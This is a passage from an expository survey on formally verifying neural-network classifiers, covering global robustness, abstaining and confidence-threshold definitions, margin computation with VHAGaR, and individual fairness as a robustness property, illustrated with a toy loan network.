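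Another approach is to describe the realistic inputs with a second neural network. A generator G turns a short list of numbers z into an image G(z). A verifier can then let z range over a box and check the combined function f(G(z)), so it considers only images G can produce. Fijalkow specifies global robustness in this way. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* instead models typical images with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, and reports far more meaningful counterexamples. *VeriFlow* (2024) uses a flow model, which generates inputs and gives their probability density, so the user can restrict X to a region of typical inputs with a chosen probability.

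One disadvantage is that the proof depends on the second network, G. If G never produces a sign half covered in snow, the proof doesn't apply to such signs, and nobody can prove that G produces every input that matters. The verifier also has more to analyse. *Generate and Verify* (2020) identifies verifiers' poor scaling to large networks as the main drawback of this approach, and comparing two inputs makes the verification problem even larger.

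A third option is to stop requiring the property to hold for every pair of inputs. *gRoMA* (2023), which describes a tool for measuring robustness, keeps δ and ε but estimates the probability that a random input x of a certain class and a random input x′ within δ of it have scores for a given class that differ by less than ε. This gives a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. But Brau and colleagues observe that adversarial changes rarely occur by chance unless they are large, so a network could have a probability close to 1 and still be easy to attack.

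Another version of the property draws x at random but still considers the worst case over changes. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, consider the probability that a random input is correctly classified and has no adversarial example nearby. They call it intractable to compute, since even a small image of a digit can have more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours. Attacks and certificates give only upper and lower bounds on it, which are often far apart. A common compromise tolerates a small share of misclassified neighbours and adds a significance level, because finite samples can't establish that share with certainty. Mu and Lim object that every such parameter needs its own justification and makes the result harder to interpret. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) places recent "probably approximately global" certificates in the same family, since their guarantee holds on average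 over the data and not for each input.

All of these probabilities rest on the assumption that future inputs will resemble past ones. Chen and colleagues argue that this often fails in security, where attackers can choose inputs unlike any in the test set. A box full of odd inputs therefore seems a more sensible X for a spam filter or a malware detector than for a camera.

### Stability without correctness

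Whatever the choice of δ, norm and X, the property does not test whether the outputs are correct. The constant network still passes with ε = 0, but it would classify only about half of the 4,000 pages in the cryptojacking data correctly, because half of them are malicious.

Chen and colleagues tested a linear classifier for detecting spam accounts on Twitter. It satisfied their small-change property without any special training for it but caught only 70.1% of the spam accounts, while an ordinary neural network that violated the property caught 86.4%. Brau and colleagues point out that a network can have a valid certificate at an input it is confidently wrong about, in which case the certificate guarantees only that the network stays wrong on nearby inputs.

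A proof of correctness needs the right answers, which a generator can sometimes supply. *Generate and Verify* uses generators with a physically meaningful input, such as an object's position, so the right answer is known for every generated image. Otherwise, researchers have to measure accuracy separately on a test set, as Fu and colleagues do.

A useful network also can't satisfy the property for every δ and ε. If two inputs a distance d apart need outputs that differ by D, the step bound requires ⌈d/δ⌉ · ε to be at least D. Chen and colleagues' classifier calls a page malicious if its score is 0 or more, and they treat a probability of 0.98 as high confidence. If the sigmoid function 1/(1 + exp(−score)) converts scores to probabilities, 0.98 corresponds to a score of about 3.9. The scores of a page with a 98% probability of being malicious and a page with a 2% probability then differ by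 about 7.8. With δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, that is 78 steps, so the two pages must differ by more than 15 standard deviations in at least one feature. The classifier can still correctly label a malicious page and a benign page that are closer together, because it only needs to give the first a positive score and the second a negative one, but it can't be that confident about both.

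## How can a classifier be robust everywhere if its classes must meet somewhere?

Under the numerical property, small steps across X can add up to a large change in the score. A predicted class, however, can't change gradually. If no single allowed change may alter the class, no sequence of allowed changes can alter it either.

### Why the class cannot be fixed everywhere

Suppose a classifier satisfies

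class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)) for every x in X and every valid input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ,

where δ is positive and X is connected, meaning that a continuous path inside X joins any two of its points. Take two inputs a and b in X, follow a path from a to b, and mark points along it so that each is at most δ from the next. The second point must have the same class as a, the third must have the same class as the second, and so on up to b. So a and b have the same class. Since they could be any two inputs, the classifier gives everything in X a single class.

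Making δ smaller doesn't help, because it only lengthens the chain. Even a rule that a change of one millionth must never flip a decision excludes every classifier that assigns more than one class on a connected X.

For example, suppose the toy network f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + max(x₁, x₂) accepts a loan applicant if z = f − 1 is positive and rejects the applicant otherwise. It rejects (0.2, 0.2), where f is 0.4, and accepts (0.8, 0.2), where f is 1.6. Six steps of 0.1 in x₁ lead from the first applicant to the second, so at least one of these steps must change the decision. Here, the decision changes between (0.5, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.2).

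The argument also works without continuous paths. Each colour value in a digital photograph has 256 levels. If δ is 1/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, every colour value can move by one level at a time, so at most 255 steps turn any photograph into any other. A network whose class never changes at this δ must give all photographs the same class. (If δ is below 1/255, no digital photograph can change at all, and every classifier passes.)

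In general, we can link two valid inputs whenever an allowed change turns one into the other and the rule applies to that change. The class must then be constant on each group of linked inputs, and it can differ only between groups. How much this restricts a classifier depends on the groups that the allowed changes create:

- Brightening adds the same amount to every pixel and cuts off values above 1. Repeated brightening turns every image white, so all images belong to one group.
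- Blackening a fixed square of nine pixels links only images that agree outside the square. A classifier that ignores those nine pixels passes, and it can still tell cats from dogs.
- Changing only a person's sensitive features links people who share all their other features. A lender's network can therefore still treat people with different incomes differently.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen state that no non-trivial classifier can satisfy the unconditional rule for a non-trivial perturbation. This claim is right for small changes to all pixels, but the second example suggests that it is too strong in general.

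But even a small tolerance in the other features can merge the groups. Athavale et al. (2024) quote a definition of fairness that compares people who differ in a sensitive feature and may also differ slightly in the others. A chain of such comparisons can alternate between men and women while income rises slightly at each step, until it links everyone to everyone else.

### Letting the classifier abstain

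The chain argument passes "same class" along from each input to the next. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, break the chain by allowing a classifier F to return an extra answer, ⊥, which means that it declines to choose a class. Their condition is that whenever ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ,

F(x) = F(x′), or F(x) = ⊥, or F(x′) = ⊥.

A chain can now go from "cat" to ⊥ and from ⊥ to "dog" without breaking the rule at any step. But it can't go straight from "cat" to "dog", so inputs with different real classes must be more than δ apart.

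To decide when to abstain, they use Lipschitz constants. Let yᵢ be the network's score for class i at the input x, let j be the class with the highest score, and let Kᵢ be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of score i. For a radius r, they compute

y⊥ = max over i ≠ j of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)·r.

The classifier answers j if yⱼ is greater than y⊥, and otherwise abstains. When it answers, no input change of size up to r can alter the network's preferred class, because such a change lowers score j by at most Kⱼr and raises any other score i by at most Kᵢr, and j leads i by more than the sum of the two.

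This is a local guarantee around x, but it applies wherever the classifier gives an answer. To get the global property for δ, Leino and colleagues set r = δ/2. If the classifier answers at both x and x′, which are at most δ apart, the point halfway between them is within δ/2 of each. The network's top class at that midpoint must match the answers at both x and x′, so the two answers agree. If the bounds Kᵢ are valid, the classifier therefore has the global property by construction, and no verifier has to search for counterexample pairs.

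In the toy network, the scores for accepting and rejecting are z and 0. Under the ℓ∞ norm, their Lipschitz constants are 2 and 0. For δ = 0.1, the radius r is 0.05, so the classifier abstains when z is between −0.1 and 0.1. This happens on 14.5% of the unit square. If we didn't know the true constant and used the product of the layers' constants, which is 4, the classifier would abstain when z is between −0.2 and 0.2, or on 28% of the square. A loose Lipschitz bound keeps the guarantee valid but makes the classifier abstain more often.

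(Leino and colleagues also give a tighter version, which replaces Kᵢ + Kⱼ with a bound on how fast the difference between the two scores can change. This helps when scores tend to rise and fall together.)

A classifier that always abstains satisfies the condition, so training has to discourage abstaining. Leino and colleagues treat ⊥ as one more class that is never the right answer. Ordinary training then penalises the network unless it picks the correct class and leads by enough to avoid ⊥. This pushes down the Lipschitz bound as well as the number of errors. They call the results GloRo Nets, and tested them on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on two sets of photographs:

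| Data | ℓ2 radius r | Correct if never abstaining | Correct under PGD attack | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.0% | 97.8% | 95.7% |
| MNIST | 1.58 | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% |

The last column counts the test images on which the abstaining classifier gives the correct answer. On a further 18.6% of CIFAR-10 images, the network ranks the correct class first, but the classifier abstains because that class's lead is too small. The PGD column is an upper bound on the share that any method could certify for the same network, so looseness in the proof accounts for at most 10.8 of those 18.6 percentage points. The rest are images whose classification a small change can flip.

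In 2021 these were the best results among methods with deterministic guarantees for the ℓ2 norm. Accuracy was still lower than that of an ordinarily trained network of the same design, which classified 85.7% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly but had a Lipschitz bound too large to certify any of them. The radius of 36/255 is also small. It allows one colour value to change by 36 levels, or all 3,072 values to change by about 0.65 of a level each.

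Leino and colleagues prove that if one classifier's local Lipschitz constants are small enough to certify a finite set of points, then another classifier exists that gives those points the same classes and certifies them all with its global constant. Certified points of different classes are more than 2r apart, which leaves room between them for a function that rises at a constant rate with distance from the boundary. Before this result, a single Lipschitz constant for all of X seemed likely to be too crude, because a network can be steep in one place and flat in another.

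Training may not find such a function, and the computed bound may exceed the true constant. On CIFAR-10 the bound was 15.8, while a search found that the true constant was at least 11.0. Using 11.0 would have raised the certified share from 58% to about 64%, so computing the global constant exactly could have added at most about 6 percentage points.

The main practical advantage is speed. The Lipschitz bound doesn't change after training, so certifying an input takes little more than running the network. Leino and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each input and gives only a probabilistic guarantee, certified more images (64.2%) but took over ten hours.

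### Protecting only confident predictions

A network can also keep answering everywhere while the guarantee covers only some of its answers. Chen and colleagues used confidence in this way for their rule-based security classifiers, and Athavale and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks in 2024. They require that, for every x in X and every x′ that an allowed change can produce,

if conf(f(x)) > κ, then class(f(x′)) = class(f(x)).

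Here conf is the confidence, the softmax value of the predicted class. The classes may still meet, but any input that an allowed change can move across the boundary must have confidence at most κ. A chain from one class to another must pass through these inputs, where the rule doesn't apply.

This definition is asymmetric, because it tests the confidence at x but not at x′. In their 2026 paper, Athavale and colleagues argue that it can be too strict. Suppose a network is 95% confident that a picture shows a dog, and changing a few pixels makes it 60% confident that the picture shows a cat. With κ = 0.8 this is a violation. But if people disregard every prediction below 80%, nobody will act on the "cat". The paper therefore proposes a symmetric definition:

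if conf(f(x)) > κ and conf(f(x′)) > κ, then class(f(x′)) = class(f(x)).

The change from dog to cat would now be a violation only if the network were more than 80% confident about the cat too.

The toy network shows how the two definitions differ. Its scores are z and 0, so its confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−|z|)). With δ = 0.1, f and z can each change by at most 0.2.

For the asymmetric form, an input is safe if |z| is greater than 0.2, because z then can't reach 0. The confidence at |z| = 0.2 is about 0.5498, so the property holds for κ ≥ 0.55. For the symmetric form, suppose z is positive at one input and negative at the other. The two values are at most 0.2 apart, so at least one is within 0.1 of zero. The confidence at |z| = 0.1 is about 0.52498, so the property holds for κ ≥ 0.525.

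Apart from rounding, these thresholds are as low as they can be. At (0.55, 0.2) and (0.45, 0.2), z is 0.1 and −0.1, so the predictions disagree, each with a confidence of 0.52498. This pair violates both forms at κ = 0.52. The predictions also disagree at (0.59, 0.2) and (0.49, 0.2), with confidences of about 0.545 and 0.505, which violates the asymmetric form at κ = 0.53 but not the symmetric one.

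The 2026 paper proves that the asymmetric property at κ implies the symmetric property at κ and at every higher threshold, and gives an example where the converse fails. The example network has one input, x, and gives its two classes the scores x and 0. With κ = 0.75, a prediction counts as confident when |x| is above ln 3, or about 1.099. Confident predictions of different classes are therefore at least 2.197 apart, so the symmetric property holds for δ = 1.5. The asymmetric property fails for the same δ because the network is confident at 1.1 but predicts the other class at −0.4, which is 1.5 away.

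By the same midpoint argument, if X is convex and a network satisfies the asymmetric form for changes of size δ, it also satisfies the symmetric form for changes of size 2δ at the same κ. Any two confident inputs within 2δ of each other have a midpoint within δ of both, and that midpoint must have the same class as each of them.

The symmetric form is also closely related to the abstaining classifier. If we replace each of a network's predictions whose confidence is at most κ with ⊥, the new classifier meets Leino and colleagues' condition exactly when the original network has the symmetric property at κ. To get the guarantee, Leino and colleagues calculate how large a lead is needed, while Athavale and colleagues choose κ and then run a verifier, which may find a counterexample or run out of time.

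### From stable scores to stable classes

The numerical property P(X, Ω, ε) gives a guarantee about classes too, even though it never mentions them. If no allowed change moves any score by more than ε, the gap between two scores moves by at most 2ε. If a network's confidence is above κ, its top score leads every other score by more than ln(κ/(1 − κ)), whatever the number of classes. So the asymmetric property holds if

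ln(κ/(1 − κ)) ≥ 2ε, which is the same as κ ≥ 1/(1 + exp(−2ε)).

The symmetric property fails only if one class leads by more than ln(κ/(1 − κ)) before the change and the other leads by more than that afterwards, so the property holds if ln(κ/(1 − κ)) is at least ε.

Fu and colleagues set a target of ε = 0.5 in their traffic-sign experiment. A network that meets it can't change class within X when its confidence is above 0.731, and two conflicting predictions can't both have confidence above 0.622. Confidence is a useful way to interpret an ε for raw scores, which have no obvious unit.

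### Finding the smallest safe margin

Choosing κ in advance is awkward if nobody knows which value the network can satisfy. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore compute the smallest threshold that works. They measure certainty by the margin, which is the predicted class's score minus the highest of the other scores, instead of by the softmax value. (Their paper calls this margin "class confidence".)

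Margin and confidence can rank predictions differently when there are more than two classes. Suppose softmax gives the top class 0.46 and each of nine other classes 0.06. The margin is ln(0.46/0.06), or about 2.04. If softmax gives the top two classes 0.52 and 0.48, the margin is only 0.08. The second prediction has higher confidence, but a far smaller change in the scores would flip it. The margin is therefore a more direct measure of how close the network is to changing its prediction, and a verifier can handle it without approximating softmax.

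The property holds for a class c and a margin m if every input that the network assigns to c with a margin of at least m stays in c under every allowed change. Raising m excludes inputs, so the property gets easier to satisfy. In the toy network with δ = 0.1, the smallest safe margin is just above 0.2, which corresponds to the asymmetric threshold of 0.55.

VHAGaR, the program that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen built, approaches this from the other side and looks for the largest margin that isn't safe:

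maximise m such that some x has margin(x) ≥ m and some allowed change gives an x′ with margin(x′) ≤ 0.

Both margins are for class c. The answer equals the smallest safe margin, up to the computer's numerical precision. This version is a search for one pair of inputs instead of a claim about all pairs, so it can be written as a mixed-integer program, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. VHAGaR gives each ReLU unit a variable that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it isn't. The product network contains two copies of the original, which doubles the number of these variables and therefore the exponent in the worst-case running time.

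The solver narrows the gap between a lower and an upper bound on the smallest safe margin as it runs, so the user can stop it early and still have a range that contains the margin. VHAGaR speeds this up.

One approach is to give the solver constraints that relate the two copies of the network. Suppose the allowed change blackens a single pixel. A first-layer unit that doesn't receive this pixel has the same value in both copies, so one 0-or-1 variable can serve for both. If the unit does receive the pixel and its weight for it is positive, blackening the pixel cannot raise the unit's value. This weaker relation still rules out some combinations of values for the unit's two variables.

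The other is an attack that finds a good lower bound before the solver starts. Since there is no given input to attack, it starts from many inputs of class c, with a wide range of margins, and alters both the inputs and the changes applied to them. It searches for pairs in which the original input has a high margin but its changed version is misclassified. The highest margin it finds is the lower bound. VHAGaR also records which units are active in most of these pairs and passes these values to the solver as a starting point.

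One test used a 540-neuron network that classifies handwritten digits and a change that blackens part of the image. After ten minutes, the plain mixed-integer program still had a large gap between its bounds. With both additions, the bounds met within 72 seconds.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen then compared VHAGaR with Marabou, a general-purpose verifier, on several image classifiers with a three-hour limit. The average gap between the bounds was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou. These gaps are in raw score units, so a gap of 1.9 could be negligible for a network whose margins reach 100 but too wide to be useful for one whose margins never exceed 2.

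The goal of one experiment was to find how large the margin for the digit 2 must be before blackening the central 3 by 3 square can't change the prediction to 3. Changes to other digits were acceptable in this targeted version, as a designer might tolerate a dog being mistaken for a cat but not for a truck. VHAGaR found the exact answer, while Marabou left a gap of 86.6. Testing sampled images instead gave a lower bound of about a third of the true value. Using that bound as the safe threshold would have meant trusting many predictions that the black square can change.

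### What a confidence threshold can hide

All of these confidence-based guarantees rely on the network having low confidence near its boundaries. This is always true at the boundary itself, where two scores tie and neither class can have a softmax value above 0.5. The guarantees therefore depend on how quickly confidence rises away from the boundary. A confidence of 0.99 requires the top score to lead by ln 99, or about 4.6. If δ is 0.1 and the lead grows by 46 per unit of distance, the network can have 99% confidence in its output for an input that an allowed change moves to the boundary. The asymmetric property then fails for every κ below 0.99.

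Confidence is also easy to alter without changing a single decision. If we multiply all of a network's scores by the same positive number, the highest score stays the highest, so every input keeps its class. But the softmax values change. For the toy network with δ = 0.1, the effect is as follows:

| Scores multiplied by | Highest confidence anywhere | Asymmetric form holds from κ | Symmetric form holds from κ |
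|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.505 | 0.5025 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.550 | 0.525 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.881 | 0.731 |
| 100 | almost 1 | 0.999999998 | 0.99995 |

These four classifiers make identical decisions and are equally easy to attack. Yet if a regulator demanded the asymmetric property at κ = 0.8, the first two would pass and the last two would fail. The first two pass only because they are never 80% confident. Someone could therefore pass such a test by shrinking the scores.

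The share of inputs that the guarantee covers is a better basis for comparison. At the lowest valid κ, the asymmetric form covers 72% of the unit square for all four classifiers, and the symmetric form covers 85.5%. Multiplying the scores doesn't change these shares. It also doesn't change which inputs the abstaining classifier abstains on, because its Lipschitz constants grow along with its scores. It therefore seems sensible to accompany a proof for a given κ with the number of realistic inputs whose confidence is above that κ.

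Athavale and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that a network with low confidence can satisfy their property vacuously. They reply that an accurate network with low confidence is badly calibrated, meaning its confidence doesn't match how often it is right, and that other methods exist to fix this. But a well-calibrated network can also have low confidence if the task is hard. Their network for German credit data was correct 71% of the time. If it were perfectly calibrated, its average confidence would be 0.71, and at least 16% of its predictions would have a confidence of 0.75 or less.

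Calibration is also an average over realistic data, whereas the property covers every input in X. So a network can be well calibrated on ordinary applicants and still be far too confident about unusual combinations of features.

The 2024 paper may contain a vacuous proof. It reports that the German credit network is robust at all input distances if the confidence is at least 0.75, and its tests let each feature change by up to 1. If the features run from 0 to 1, such a change can turn any applicant into any other, so every applicant with a confidence of at least 0.75 must have the same class as everyone else. But the verifier found counterexamples for thresholds below 0.7, so the network uses both classes. Under that assumption about the features, no applicant can have a confidence of at least 0.75, and the proof doesn't apply to any applicant.

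The chain argument raises a similar doubt about the paper's law-school network, which predicts whether students will pass the bar exam. The paper reports that this network is robust for confidence values above 0.5. With two classes, every prediction except an exact tie has a confidence above 0.5. If the threshold κ was exactly 0.5, the network must predict the same result for any two students linked by a chain of small changes, so the proof would be valid but the network would barely use its inputs.

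By 2026, Athavale and colleagues were checking for this problem by having their verifier test, as it ran, whether certain inputs reached the required confidence. It found such inputs for every benchmark except the aircraft collision-avoidance network, so the proofs for that network may be vacuous. However, finding one confident input doesn't rule out a vacuous proof. The symmetric form compares only confident predictions, so it holds trivially unless at least two classes reach the threshold. A network that confidently gave every input the same answer would pass the check and satisfy the property.

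### Whether anyone rejects the uncertain answers

The symmetric form permits a confident "dog" to become an unconfident "cat" on the grounds that nobody will rely on the unconfident prediction. This is reasonable if the network's users discard predictions with confidence below κ or send them to a person for review. Athavale and colleagues describe rejecting uncertain predictions as a common way to limit risk.

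Many systems just act on the class with the highest score, though. Suppose a browser blocks web pages that a classifier labels malicious and runs all others. An attacker has a page that the classifier labels malicious with 95% confidence, and makes a small change after which the classifier labels it benign with 60% confidence. With κ = 0.8, the symmetric property allows this switch in label, and the browser runs the page. The asymmetric property forbids the switch, so it is the better choice for a system that acts on every prediction, even when confidence is low.

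Neither form protects an input whose confidence starts below κ, so the only safeguard for it is outside the network. A lender could have staff review every application below the threshold, but it would then need enough staff to review, for example, 28% of applications if the coverage figures showed that share falling below κ.

The rejection threshold also has to be at least as high as the κ in the proof. If a verifier proves the symmetric property for κ = 0.9 but the lender acts on anything above 0.8, two nearly identical applicants can receive opposite decisions, each with confidence 0.85. An abstaining classifier avoids this mismatch because the rejection rule is part of the classifier. It still needs a fallback for when it returns ⊥, which can be hard to arrange for urgent decisions, such as when two aircraft are on a collision course.

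## How does individual fairness become a robustness property?

A rule against discrimination also compares pairs of inputs, but each pair describes two people who deserve the same treatment, and a network may represent them with very different numbers. P(X, Ω, ε) can still express this rule because Ω can also contain large changes.

### Similar people and similar outcomes

The best-known formal version of this idea comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They start with a distance d(x, y) that measures how different two people are for a particular task, such as repaying a loan. A classifier M may use chance, so it gives each person a probability distribution over outcomes instead of a single outcome. It is fair if

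D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for all people x and y,

where D measures how far apart two distributions are. If the only outcomes are acceptance and rejection, D can simply be the difference between the two acceptance probabilities. Two applicants at a distance of 0.1 may then have acceptance probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, but not 0.6 and 0.8. This is a Lipschitz condition with K = 1, in which d replaces the norm of the difference between the inputs.

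The toy network f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + max(x₁, x₂) can define such a lottery. Its output on the unit square is between 0 and 2, so f/2 can serve as the probability of acceptance. Since f has a Lipschitz constant of 2 under the ℓ∞ norm, two applicants' probabilities never differ by more than the ℓ∞ distance between them. The lottery would be fair if that distance were the right measure of similarity.

The lottery has no sharp boundary between classes, but two identical applicants with an acceptance probability of 0.5 get different decisions half the time. If the lender instead accepts everyone whose probability is at least 0.5, identical applicants get the same decision, but applicants at 0.499 and 0.501 get opposite decisions.

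Dwork and colleagues contrast their condition with statistical parity, which requires each outcome to go to the same share of every group. A lender could approve 60% of men and 60% of women while choosing the men by their finances and the women at random. This would satisfy statistical parity, but the lender would reject many women whose finances were as good as those of the men it approved.

Dwork and colleagues say that one of the most challenging aspects of their framework is justifying the assumption that the distance d is available. They suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply d.

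### People who differ only in sensitive features

Much of the work on verifying networks avoids this choice by using a narrower rule, which requires two people who differ only in sensitive features to get the same output, or nearly the same. This rule is a special case of the definition in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha, 2020), which sorts the features into groups and limits how far the features in each group may differ. A model is biased if two people are within all these limits and their outputs differ by more than ε. Setting the limit to infinity for sensitive features and zero for all others gives the narrower rule. John and colleagues credit this rule to earlier papers on software testing and use it in their experiments.

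One linear classifier predicts from census data whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. It predicted that a married 60-year-old white man with a bachelor's degree, who worked eight hours a week in a professional job, earned that much. Changing only his race from "White" to "Other" flipped the prediction, so the two inputs are a counterexample pair.

The narrow rule also fits Dwork and colleagues' framework, which allows d to be zero for two different people. If d is zero for people who differ only in sensitive features, they must receive identical distributions. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) relaxes this condition by letting outputs differ by up to d + τ, where τ is a small constant. When d is zero, τ alone limits how much the outputs may differ, as ε does.

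To obtain the rule from P(X, Ω, ε), split each change Δx into a sensitive part Δx_S and a non-sensitive part Δx_N, and let

Ω = {Δx : Δx_N = 0}.

The property then requires ‖f(x + Δx) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in X and every valid input x + Δx with the same non-sensitive features as x. The sensitive features can change by any amount that leaves the input valid.

*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) distinguishes fairness for a single sample (local) from fairness for a whole domain (global). Local fairness is easy to check when the sensitive features have few values. With two genders and 80 ages, for example, there are 160 versions of a person, so 160 runs of the network are enough. Local robustness can't be checked this way, because a ball around an input contains infinitely many points. Global fairness is harder to check than local fairness because it covers every combination of non-sensitive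 features in X.

Fu and colleagues print the definition of individual fairness backwards. They use SF for the sensitive features and write Ω = {Δx : Δx_SF = 0}. This fixes the sensitive features and lets all the others change. If age were the sensitive feature, everyone of the same age would have to get nearly the same score, however much their incomes differed. A network that scored people by age alone would satisfy this definition with ε = 0, and one that ignored age and used income could violate it.

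The rest of their paper shows that this is a slip. Their summary of earlier work describes inputs that differ only in sensitive features. A later remark rules out any change to a non-sensitive feature by giving it an infinite norm. In the credit experiment, they keep the printed formula but let SF stand for every feature except age, so only age varies. Their results are therefore about fairness in the usual sense.

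### The example network with a sensitive feature

Suppose x₂ is a sensitive input in the toy network and X is the unit square. For a given x₁, the output is lowest, at 2x₁, when x₂ ≤ x₁, and highest, at x₁ + 1, when x₂ = 1. Changing x₂ can therefore move the output by at most 1 − x₁.

The worst case is at x₁ = 0, where the network outputs 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (0, 1), so ε* = 1. If X includes only applicants with x₁ of at least 0.9, ε* falls to 0.1 for the same network, because the smaller X leaves out the applicants for whom x₂ matters most.

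Suppose the lender accepts an applicant if f is at least 1. It always accepts applicants with x₂ = 1, since x₁ + 1 can't be less than 1, but accepts those with x₂ = 0 only if x₁ is at least 0.5. Changing x₂ therefore changes the decision exactly when x₁ is below 0.5. Every rejected applicant is in this range, so raising x₂ to 1 would reverse every rejection.

Here too, a small ε doesn't guarantee equal decisions. The network 2x₁ + 0.01x₂ has ε* = 0.01, but with the same cut-off, changing x₂ can still flip the decision when 0.495 ≤ x₁ < 0.5. If x₁ is uniformly distributed, that affects one applicant in 200. A lender who wants to rule this out has to require equal classes instead of similar scores.

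### Why exact fairness leaves room for boundaries

The chain argument that forces a single class under small changes doesn't apply to exact fairness. If Ann has the same non-sensitive features as Bea, and Bea has the same ones as Cleo, then Ann has the same ones as Cleo. A chain of allowed changes therefore never reaches anyone with different non-sensitive features. (Being close isn't like this, since Ann can be close to Bea and Bea close to Cleo while Ann and Cleo are further apart.)

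In the unit square, the linked groups are the lines on which x₁ is constant. A classifier that accepts everyone with x₁ ≥ 0.5 and rejects everyone else gives each line a single class. It therefore satisfies the rule without abstaining, using a confidence threshold, or giving everyone the same class.

For the same reason, ε = 0 is a realistic target for scores. A network is fair with ε = 0 exactly when the non-sensitive features determine its output for everyone the property covers. The network 2x₁ meets this condition and is still useful. By contrast, a network that is (δ, 0)-globally robust on a connected set must be constant there.

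The effects of several allowed changes also can't add up to more than ε. Changing someone's age from 30 to 50 and then from 50 to 70 is equivalent to one allowed change from 30 to 70.

### A tolerance brings the problem back

Athavale and colleagues (2024) quote a definition of fairness that lets the non-sensitive features differ too, up to some tolerance. This makes sense because a woman who earns one dollar less than a man should presumably be treated like him.

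But a classifier that accepts everyone with x₁ ≥ 0.5 and ignores the sensitive feature x₂ can still violate the definition. With a tolerance of 0.01 in x₁, the points (0.499, 0) and (0.501, 1) form a counterexample pair, because the classifier rejects the first and accepts the second. A violation is therefore no longer evidence that the sensitive feature mattered.

No other classifier with two classes on the unit square can pass either, because chains of such comparisons link all the inputs.

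The tolerance does no harm if all the non-sensitive features are categorical. Different categories are a distance of 1 apart, and Athavale and colleagues set the tolerance for these features to 0.5, so the categories must match. They explain that earlier fairness verifiers relied on categorical features in this way. For continuous features, Athavale and colleagues use a confidence threshold κ, as they do for robustness.

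That threshold works less well for fairness, because a change to a sensitive feature can be large. Suppose the toy network's two scores are f − 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Its most confident rejection is at (0, 0), with confidence 0.731, and raising x₂ to 1 turns it into an acceptance. The asymmetric form of the property, which protects every prediction with confidence above κ, therefore holds only if κ is at least 0.731. No prediction in the square has higher confidence, so the property then protects none of them. The symmetric form, which compares only pairs of confident predictions, holds once κ is about 0.583 or higher. The worst pair is at x₁ = 1/3, where changing x₂ from 0 to 1 moves f from 2/3 to 4/3.

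(Athavale and colleagues' formula also requires every sensitive feature to differ. If gender and ethnicity were both sensitive, it would never directly compare a man and a woman of the same ethnicity. This doesn't affect their fairness experiments, which use one sensitive feature at a time.)

The exact rule already achieves much of what the tolerance is for. Suppose a network is exactly fair within ε, and compare a man who earns u with a woman who earns v and is otherwise the same. We can change the man's income first and his gender second, which gives

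|f(u, man) − f(v, woman)| ≤ |f(u, man) − f(v, man)| + ε.

The gap between their scores is at most ε larger than the gap between the scores of two men with those incomes. If one dollar of income changes the score a lot, it does so for men too. That instability is a good reason to object to the network, but a separate limit on how much small changes in income affect the score can deal with it.

### When one property implies the other

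Norm-bounded robustness implies fairness if every possible change to the sensitive features is within the norm bound. Suppose a network is (δ, ε)-globally robust on a box, and its only sensitive feature has a range of r. If r ≤ δ, the network is also fair with the same ε. With several sensitive features, each range must be at most δ under the ℓ∞ norm. Under the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared ranges must be at most δ.

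If r is greater than δ, we can cross the range in steps of at most δ, which gives a weaker fairness bound of ⌈r/δ⌉ · ε. The toy network is (0.1, 0.2)-globally robust and x₂ has a range of 1, so changing x₂ can move the output by at most 10 × 0.2 = 2. The true maximum is 1. The bound is loose because the robustness property also allows x₁ to change at every step.

This argument works only if the property holds at every step along the way. There are many valid ages between 30 and 70, but a gender feature coded as 0 or 1 has no valid values in between. If X contains only valid codes, a network can be robust for δ = 0.1 and still respond to gender in any way. If X is a box that includes intermediate gender values such as 0.5, the steps exist and the bound holds. The guarantee then depends on meaningless inputs, which are usually a drawback of boxes.

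Even then, this is a poor way to get fairness. Suppose every feature ranges from 0 to 1. Under the ℓ∞ norm, any two applicants are at most 1 apart, the same distance as a full change in age, so the steps that limit the effect of age limit the difference between any two applicants' scores equally. In their credit experiment, Fu and colleagues wanted ε = 0.01 for changes in age. To guarantee this with steps of δ = 0.1, a network would have to be (0.1, 0.001)-globally robust, and then no two applicants could have scores more than 0.01 apart. The limit is a little looser under the ℓ2 norm. With 20 features, the most distant applicants are about 4.5 apart, so their scores could differ by up to 0.045.

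Fairness does not protect against changes to non-sensitive features. The network 1,000x₁ is perfectly fair with respect to the sensitive feature x₂, but a change of 0.1 in x₁ moves its output by 100. Someone who wants both kinds of stability therefore has to require both. As in the example of the man and the woman, changing both kinds of feature together then moves the output by at most the sum of the two limits, as long as the requirements also cover the intermediate input, where only one kind has changed.

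### Tests of both properties on trained networks

These examples show that a network can have one property without the other, but trained networks might still tend to have both or neither. Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *RobustFair*, using six-layer networks on four standard datasets about people: census income, German credit, bank marketing and reoffending. They count a prediction as fair if it stays the same for every combination of values of the person's sensitive features. Unlike P(X, Ω, ε), their definition of robustness requires the prediction to be correct after the input changes, so they sort predictions by correctness and fairness.

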